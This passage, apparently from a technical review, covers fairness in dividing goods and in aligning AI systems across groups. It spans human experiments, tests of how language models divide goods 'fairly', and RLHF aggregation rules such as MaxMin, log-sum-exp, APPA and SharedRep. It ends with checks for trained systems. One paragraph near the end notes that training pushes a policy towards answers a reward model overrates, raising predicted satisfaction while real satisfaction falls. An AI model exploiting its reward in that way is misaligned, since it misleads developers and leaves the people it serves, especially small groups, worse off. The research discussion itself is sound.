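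Together, the experiments count against maximising the total when that leaves somebody far behind, but they don't settle what should replace it. The bargainers tended to favour equality and the drink-choosers the worst-off, while Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the greatest total to doing the best for the worst-off.

### Equality at zero

None of these experiments directly asked people to judge an equal outcome in which everyone gets nothing. In the bargaining study, everyone in a group got zero if the group failed to agree. Judging by the published counts, this happened in 21 of 384 groups. But those groups ran out of time, which doesn't show that they thought zero was fair.

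The questionnaire comes closest, because the students could have thrown everything away and left everyone equal at zero. In the problem with goods A, B and C, fewer than 2% of students can have done so, although 70% threw away good C, which was worth 5 points out of 100.

The other two studies included no proposals that give a group nothing. Gates and colleagues used only positive levels of satisfaction. Moore and colleagues set the minimum benefit at 1, because the product rule breaks down with smaller numbers. Participants in these studies therefore never had to say whether giving one group nothing is as bad as giving every group nothing, although the product rule scores both at zero.

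### Language models as dividers

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave the ten questionnaire problems to four language models and asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. The table shows how often the models' and the students' answers met each criterion.

| | Smallest possible gap | Envy-free | Best for the worst-off | Pareto optimal | Greatest total |
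|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 31% | 44% | 34% | 46% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 41% | 33% | 69% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 51% | 24% | 54% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 39% | 14% | 40% | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 26% | 14% | 71% | 36% |

The students chose the most equal division about four times as often as any model did. In the problem where a third of the students gave everyone 45, GPT-4o did so once in 100 answers and the other models never did. The table is not a ranking of what the students valued, because most problems have several envy-free divisions (one has 28) and only one perfectly equal division.

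The models' answers changed when they could choose from a list. Hosseini and Khanna gave them five problems, each with four or five possible divisions, including a perfectly equal one. GPT-4o picked the equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama almost never picked it. In another test, every division was unequal, and the gap between the best-off and worst-off ranged from 20 to 72 points. GPT-4o chose the smallest gap in 89 of 100 answers and Claude in 73, while Gemini chose the largest gap in 93 and Llama in 73.

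For GPT-4o and Claude, then, the shortage of equal divisions may reflect difficulty in finding them. According to their explanations, the models usually handed out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which rarely leads to an equal division. Even when told to give everyone exactly the same value, GPT-4o succeeded in only 3% to 37% of answers, depending on the problem, and Claude in 0% to 12%. When asked instead for the greatest total value, which only requires giving each good to whoever values it most, Claude succeeded in at least 85% of answers.

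The answers also changed with the wording of the prompt. When it asked for "an allocation" without mentioning fairness, all four models mostly maximised the total. Asking for the answer in a fixed computer-readable format from the start changed Claude's most common division in seven problems out of ten, and GPT-4o's in three. The models, like the students, could throw goods away, so an outcome worth zero to everyone was possible, but none of the lists included one.

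### What models do with the word "fair"

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested three of the same models on a much larger scale, using tens of thousands of randomly generated problems. A typical prompt asked the model to divide 15 goods fairly among five people. The researchers compared the total value of each division with the greatest possible total. They also measured how close each division came to giving everyone a proportional share, based on the person who fell furthest short.

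| | Total satisfaction, as a share of the maximum | Fraction of a proportional share that everyone reaches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 12% |
| Nash product rule | 86% | 81% |

On average, the models' "fair" divisions left the worst-off person with about a fifth of a proportional share or less. The Nash product rule raised that to about four fifths while lowering the total by only six to eight percentage points. The worst-off person still falls short of a full proportional share because the goods are indivisible.

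Differences in the scale of people's values are part of the explanation. In a typical problem, one person's values might add up to 450 and another's to 1,050, so maximising the total favours the second person. As the researchers made these differences larger, the models' totals stayed high and their divisions became less fair. The models did better on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods where each user spreads 1,000 points over the goods. But they also did better there than on random problems in which everyone's values had nearly the same total, so scale can't be the full explanation.

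Cookson and colleagues also told the models to give only the division, with no reasoning. This may have made the results worse, because the required format greatly affected answers in Hosseini and Khanna's tests. The models behaved much the same whether they were dividing heirlooms between siblings or machines between teams at a company.

All the models in these two studies date from 2024. Later models are far better at calculation, so they may no longer fail to find an equal division, but they could still interpret "fair" in the same way. Cookson and colleagues expect patterns that all three models share to persist in more capable ones, because these patterns may come from training data the models have in common.

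The researchers also tried to steer the models towards *envy-freeness up to one good*, which allows one person to envy another only if removing a single good from the other's bundle would end the envy. Defining this as a fairness criterion in the prompt helped, but the results still got worse as the differences between people's totals grew. GPT-4o and Gemini did better, and their results held steady, when the researchers gave them the same condition as a purely mathematical problem, with no mention of fairness or of dividing goods. Claude still favoured the total. To avoid the problem, Cookson and colleagues suggest leaving the division to a conventional algorithm with a proven guarantee. A language model could first read descriptions of the goods and work out, for example, which ones are substitutes or where somebody has probably entered a value by mistake.

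## Training a system to the chosen standard and checking it

To train a system to the chosen standard, a developer relies on a reward model's predictions instead of people's actual satisfaction. The outcome therefore depends on how the developer fits that model, how they combine different groups' rewards, and how much data each group provides.

### From comparisons to a policy

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, give the formulas behind reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model gives each answer a score r and assumes that a person prefers answer y to answer z with probability

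1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

After fitting the scores to people's comparisons, the developer trains the policy to maximise its average score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

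In the earlier example where annotators split 51–49 between two answers, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(51/49), or 0.04. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, training produces these results.

| β | How often the system gives the larger group's answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 0.05 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 98% |
| 0 | 100% |

The smaller group's share therefore depends on β, which developers use to keep the model close to its starting behaviour, not to divide influence between groups. If 70% of annotators prefer the first answer, the two answers' scores differ by 0.85, and the system gives the first answer practically every time when β is 0.05.

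A single reward model can also fit conflicting groups badly when none of them is a majority. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, with 20 each preferring concise, detailed and technical answers. A reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons predicted 56% of the choices in one group, which they call the majority, but only 41% and 40% in the other two. Its overall accuracy was 47%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Fitting separate models to clusters of similar comparisons raised the three groups' figures to 64%, 69% and 73%. Because the groups are the same size, this isn't evidence that large groups' preferences override those of small ones.

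### Rules for combining group rewards

If the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, they can fit one reward model per group and then combine the rewards. The simplest rules take the average or the minimum. A formula from a 2024 paper by Chanwoo Park and colleagues covers both of these and the rules in between:

(1/α) × ln[(e^(αr₁) + e^(αr₂) + … + e^(αrₙ)) / n],

where r₁ to rₙ are the n groups' rewards. This *log-sum-exp* rule is close to the average when α is near 0. It approaches the minimum as α becomes very negative, and the maximum as α becomes very large.

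The developer can combine the groups' rewards for each answer separately, or first average each group's reward over all the system's answers and then combine the averages. These can lead to very different policies. In the earlier three-person example, where two people value only A, one values only B and nobody values C, the rules lead to the following policies if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

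| Rule | Combining rewards for each answer | Combining each person's average |
|---|---|---|
| Average | All A | All A |
| Log-sum-exp, α = −2 | All A | 67% A, 33% B |
| Log-sum-exp, α = −10 | All A | 53% A, 47% B |
| Minimum | A, B and C all score 0 | 50% A, 50% B |

Combining people's rewards separately for each answer gives each option one fixed score, so the system does best by always choosing the highest-scoring option. If the score is the minimum of people's rewards, it gives no guidance, because every option leaves somebody with 0 and so they all score the same. Averaging each person's rewards across answers before combining them lets the system make up for a person's loss on some answers with gains for that person on other answers.

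Taking the average maximizes the total but guarantees nobody anything. Taking the minimum of people's averages is the first step of leximin. Log-sum-exp with a negative α gives extra weight to the worse-off, as in Parfit's Priority View, but doesn't guarantee a proportional share. Depending on α, the third person can get anything from 0 to almost 1/2. None of these rules ranks an option higher for making somebody worse off and nobody better off, so none ranks doing nothing above an option that someone values.

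Another approach is to change the weights during training. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed giving more weight to groups that the system has served badly so far. They developed the method further in *APPA* (2026). APPA keeps a running average h of each group's past rewards and gives the group a weight proportional to

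e^((1 − h)/0.1).

If three groups have running averages of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the third gets 91% of the weight. APPA then puts the weights α₁ to αₙ into a version of log-sum-exp,

ln[(e^(α₁r₁) + … + e^(αₙrₙ)) / n],

which behaves roughly like a weighted average because the weights add up to 1 and the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

In the three-person example, this formula favours A until the third person's running average is about 0.06 below the others', then favours B. A policy that could adjust smoothly would settle near 53% A and 47% B, which is close to equal satisfaction. But the weights depend on past rewards, so if the policy swung between A and B during training, the final system might do only one of them.

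### Experiments with survey answers

Both papers use 2,554 questions from international opinion surveys and treat each country as a group. A small language model estimates how people would answer, either by giving a probability for each possible answer or by ranking the answers. Each country's reward depends on how closely this estimate matches the answers that a separate model predicts for that country. The groups share only their rewards, not their raw data.

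In the 2025 paper, two of the six reward formulas measure the model's distance from a country's answers, so 0 is a perfect match and larger numbers are worse. Training maximises reward, so using these formulas as printed would push the model away from every country's answers. Srewa and colleagues don't mention reversing the sign, but they presumably did, because one of the distances fell from 0.10 to about 0.05 during training.

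Taking the minimum before reversing the sign of the distance would focus training on the wrong country, because the smallest distance belongs to the best-served one. Similarly, if h were an average of distances, the adaptive weights would favour countries that the system already served well. The 2026 paper avoids both problems by defining the reward as 1 minus the distance.

The adaptive method may also have had little effect in some of the 2025 experiments. It switches to a plain average whenever an equality score, described below, reaches 0.9. With cosine similarity as the reward, the model's equality score was already 0.97 before this stage of training, and the adaptive method's results were almost the same as the plain average's. APPA raised the threshold to 0.99.

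The text of the 2025 paper reports that, for one of the ranking rewards, the adaptive method achieved the best result for the worst-served country, 0.61. But the results table lists 0.61 as the average over countries. The worst-served country scored 0.45 under the adaptive method and 0.47 under plain averaging.

In the 2026 paper, Srewa and colleagues tested three small models and added a second dataset, whose groups are parts of the US population, such as Republicans or people in the South. The table gives the reward of the worst-served group, where 1 is a perfect match. The starting point is a model fine-tuned on the most common answer to each question.

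| Groups and task | Model | Starting point | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, probabilities | Gemma-2-2B | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| Countries, rankings | Gemma-2-2B | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
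| US groups, rankings | Gemma-2-2B | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

APPA did best for the worst-served country in all six comparisons. The paper's headline improvement of up to 28% over averaging matches the result for Gemma's country rankings, where the reward was 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with averaging. But Gemma scored 0.434 before any fine-tuning, so most of that gain recovered reward lost in earlier training.

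The results for US groups are weaker. The minimum rule did better than APPA for two of the three models. With Gemma and Qwen, APPA raised the equality scores from 0.63 to 0.71 and from 0.59 to 0.70, respectively, but the worst-served group ended up slightly worse off than at the starting point.

### Testing the equality score

For each question, Srewa and colleagues calculate

1 / (1 + CoV²),

where CoV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. They then average this over all the questions. The table applies the formula to some invented rewards, on a scale where each group's best attainable reward is 1.

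| Groups' rewards | Equality score | Lowest reward | Proportional share for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | No |
| 99 groups at 1, one at 0 | 0.99 | 0 | No |

The first set of rewards gets a perfect score, although every group would be far better off with the second. With 100 groups, the score is 0.99 even when one group gets nothing. That is high enough for APPA to switch to a plain average and stop giving the neglected group extra weight.

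If every group's reward is 0, the formula divides by zero. An appendix to the 2026 paper sets the score to 1 whenever all the rewards are identical, on the grounds that identical rewards are maximally fair. The researchers score each question separately, so the three-person example produces a strange ranking.

| Policy | Average equality score |
|---|---|
| All C | 1.00 |
| All A | 0.67 |
| Half A, half B | 0.50 |

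Doing nothing gets the best score, and the policy that gives everyone 1/2 on average gets the worst. Each time the system chooses A or B, some people get 1 and others get 0. Each choice is scored separately before the scores are averaged, so the result ignores how the gains balance out across choices.

The equality score also depends on where the scale's zero is. Two groups with similarity scores of 0.95 and 0.90 have an equality score of 0.999. If we measure the same groups by distance instead, their distances are 0.05 and 0.10, and their equality score is 0.90.

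APPA uses the equality score only to decide when to apply its adaptive weights, so training doesn't directly reward the system for doing nothing. If inequality is part of the reward itself, the developer needs to guard against equally poor outcomes. Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-MARL*, do this in a simulation of disaster relief. Each relief centre has its own policy for dividing perishable supplies between local people, a reserve and the other centres. All the centres receive the same reward, which has three parts:

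- It rises with the proportion of demand that the worst-served centre meets.
- It falls as the gaps between centres grow.
- It includes an extra penalty if the whole network meets less than a set proportion of demand.

The gap term is the same whether every centre meets 10% of demand or 90%, but the first term favours the higher level. A large enough penalty for gaps could still reward the system for withholding supplies from better-served areas. The extra penalty discourages this if total service falls too low.

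Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on simulated disasters and on a case study of Hurricane Ian in six Florida counties. On average, centres that trained together had smaller gaps and better service at the worst-served centre than centres that trained independently or followed simple sharing rules. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that learned cooperation is worth using over simple rules when the priority is protecting the worst-served communities.

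### Groups with little data

Training for the worst-off group works only if the developer can tell what that group wants. MaxMin-RLHF, introduced by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, fits a reward model to each group and trains the policy to raise the lowest average reward among the groups. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that each reward model learns only from its own group's comparisons. The error in a model's estimates is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so the reward model for a group that provides 100 out of 10,000 comparisons would have about ten times as much error as one trained on all of them.

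An alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, uses everyone's comparisons to learn features that matter to people in general, such as whether an answer is correct. It then learns how much weight each group gives each feature. It still trains the policy to raise the lowest group average.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on film reviews and school maths problems. For the reviews, the simulated majority wanted short texts, while the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment but also about length. For the maths problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

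| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences, the same max-min objective gave the minority 0.81 for reviews and 0.42 for maths. SharedRep came closer than MaxMin to these figures for reviews at every minority size, and for maths when the minority provided 10% of the data or less. MaxMin did better for maths at 15% and 20%. Sharing features may stop helping once a group has enough data of its own. The design of the experiments also favours SharedRep, because the two groups always had something in common.

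### Guaranteed shares without group labels

Developers often don't know which annotators belong to the same group. They may know only, for each pair of answers, the percentage of people who prefer one to the other, which isn't enough to work out how many people like each answer best. Suppose half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison between two answers is then a 50–50 tie, as it would be if all six possible rankings were equally common. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and is the favourite of a third of people in the second.

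Kim and colleagues work around this by calculating an upper limit on the share of people who could have each option as their favourite. If 60% of people prefer some other option to A, at most 40% can have A as their favourite. Their rule finds the lowest such limit for each option and chooses each option for a share of the time proportional to its limit. With two groups of 51% and 49%, the split is 51 to 49.

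In the example with three options, every limit is 50%, so each option is chosen a third of the time. If the first population is the real one, A is chosen only two thirds as often as it would be under random dictator. Kim and colleagues prove that with M options, no method based only on such comparisons can guarantee a group more than 2/M of the time that random dictator would give it. Their standard also counts only people's first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second counts for nothing.

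One test of the new rule used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard training gave no time to at least one film that was somebody's favourite. The new rule gave every film at least 49% of its proportional time, but the chance that a random person would prefer the system's recommendation to a randomly chosen film fell from 78% to 60%.

Results with a language model were mixed. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on simulated preferences between ten colours, their method gave the worst-treated colour 9% of its proportional share, compared with 0% under a standard method. On a larger set of general prompts, the worst-treated type of answer got 14% compared with 13% when answers differed in level of expertise, and 50% compared with 38% when they differed in style.

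*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward models and gives each a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two answers, the total weight of the models that score the first higher equals the proportion of people who prefer it. If people split 70–30 between two answers, a single model that scores the majority's choice higher has a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. Ten equally weighted models have no error if seven score that answer higher and three score it lower.

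Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε. For each of four datasets, they trained eight models based on Llama-3-8B. Two to four models were enough to bring the error below the lowest that a single model could achieve if it always chose one of the two answers. That benchmark is fairly easy to beat, because an ordinary reward model can represent a 70–30 split by giving the two answers similar scores.

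The developer can then aggregate policies instead of rewards by training a separate policy for each reward model. For each request, the system picks one of these policies at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. This is a weighted form of random dictator, with reward models in place of people. It therefore guarantees each viewpoint a share proportional to its weight, but it can miss compromises. Halpern and colleagues suggest other ways to use the policies, such as presenting all their answers together, merging them into one or letting users choose a policy.

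Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a small group is represented. Suppose 5% of people disagree with everyone else about every answer. A set of models that ignores them has a squared error of only 0.0025. Halpern and colleagues also propose removing models that disagree with the population unusually often, in case those models represent extreme views. This could remove the only model representing the 5%. A developer who wants to protect small groups therefore has to decide which unusual views count as parties before removing outliers.

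### Writing a statement for everyone

Sometimes a group wants the system to write a single text on its behalf. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) represents each participant by a language model, which can be a general model prompted with that person's opinion. A text's value to a participant is the probability that their model would write it.

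Blair and Larson first consider a lottery over texts. They arrange the possible texts in a tree, where each branch adds a word or part of a word, and find the lottery with the largest product of expected values. This is the Nash product rule, so the lottery is in the core. The system can generate a text from the lottery one step at a time, choosing each branch in proportion to the total probability that the lottery gives to the texts beyond it.

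They checked this on an artificial tree with three choices at each of four steps, which gives 81 texts. No group could use just its proportional share of the probability to improve on the Nash lottery, but groups could improve on choosing a text at random or always choosing the text with the highest total value. Real statements are much harder because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Three choices at each of 50 steps produce more than 10²³ texts.

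The lottery's guarantee doesn't apply if the participants need one definite statement. For that case, Blair and Larson search for the text with the highest value for the participant who values it least. They report better results for the worst-off participant than earlier methods achieved, including the Habermas Machine, which generates complete statements and then puts them through a voting procedure.

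These results depend on treating probability as satisfaction. A text of 10 words, each with a probability of 1/2, has a value of 1 in 1,024, and a text of 20 such words about 1 in a million. By this measure, people nearly always prefer shorter statements. If a participant's model is less predictable, it also gives every text a lower probability, so the search may treat that person as the worst-off whatever the statement says.

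### Checking a trained system

Before training, the developer should decide who the parties are and fix the zero and unit of each party's scale. Otherwise, the developer could later choose scales that make the result look equal. The developer can estimate each party's best attainable satisfaction by training a separate system for that party alone, then test the shared system on new cases and report five results.

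| Result to report | Failure it reveals | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best-off and worst-off parties | Some parties do much worse than others | Everyone gets nothing |
| Lowest level of satisfaction | At least one party gets little or nothing | Other parties could have more at nobody's expense |
| Each party's level compared with 1/n of its best attainable | A party falls below its proportional share | A large group gets less than its members' combined claim |
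| The same figures for subgroups | A good average hides neglected members | Neglect of people outside the listed subgroups |
| The worst individual cases for each party | A good average hides cases where the party gets nothing | Small losses spread over many cases |

In the three-person example, the policy of 10% A, 10% B and 80% C has a gap of 0 but fails the third check. The developer can detect waste above the proportional minimum by training several systems and seeing whether one is better for every party.

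The third check is only useful if zero on the scale means that a party gets nothing it values. In Srewa and colleagues' tests, the worst-served country had a similarity score of 0.67 with Gemma even before fine-tuning. With ten countries, a proportional share would be 0.1, so almost any system would pass. The check would be harder to pass if it measured improvement over an uninformative answer, such as one that gives every option equal probability.

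The choice of groups can hide the worst result. In the 2026 paper's chart of eight US groups, the lowest score for Gemma with APPA is 0.88, but the lowest across all the US groups is 0.84. Treating each country as one group also hides minorities within it. The developer should choose the subgroups before seeing the results and ask the parties which kinds of cases matter most to them.

Small samples can make the worst-off group look worse than it is. Suppose a system satisfies each of 20 groups in half of all cases, and the developer tests 100 cases per group. The lowest measured satisfaction rate will typically be about 41% by chance alone. The developer can check whether the shortfall is real by retesting that group on new cases.

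A check that relies on the same reward model as the training can't show how satisfied people are. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the model's predicted comparisons unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine which score should count as zero. A group that prefers one answer to another may love the first or think both are poor.

Training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. Predicted satisfaction can then rise while people's actual satisfaction falls, especially for small groups, whose reward models are the least accurate. Matching a group's opinions also does not necessarily satisfy its members. Halpern and colleagues note that a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested issues, and some people may want information that challenges their views.

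The developer needs to ask people from each party to judge the finished system's answers, including whether the answers are of any use to them. The developer should also look for people who have stopped using the system, because a survey of current users will miss anyone who quit after getting nothing they valued.
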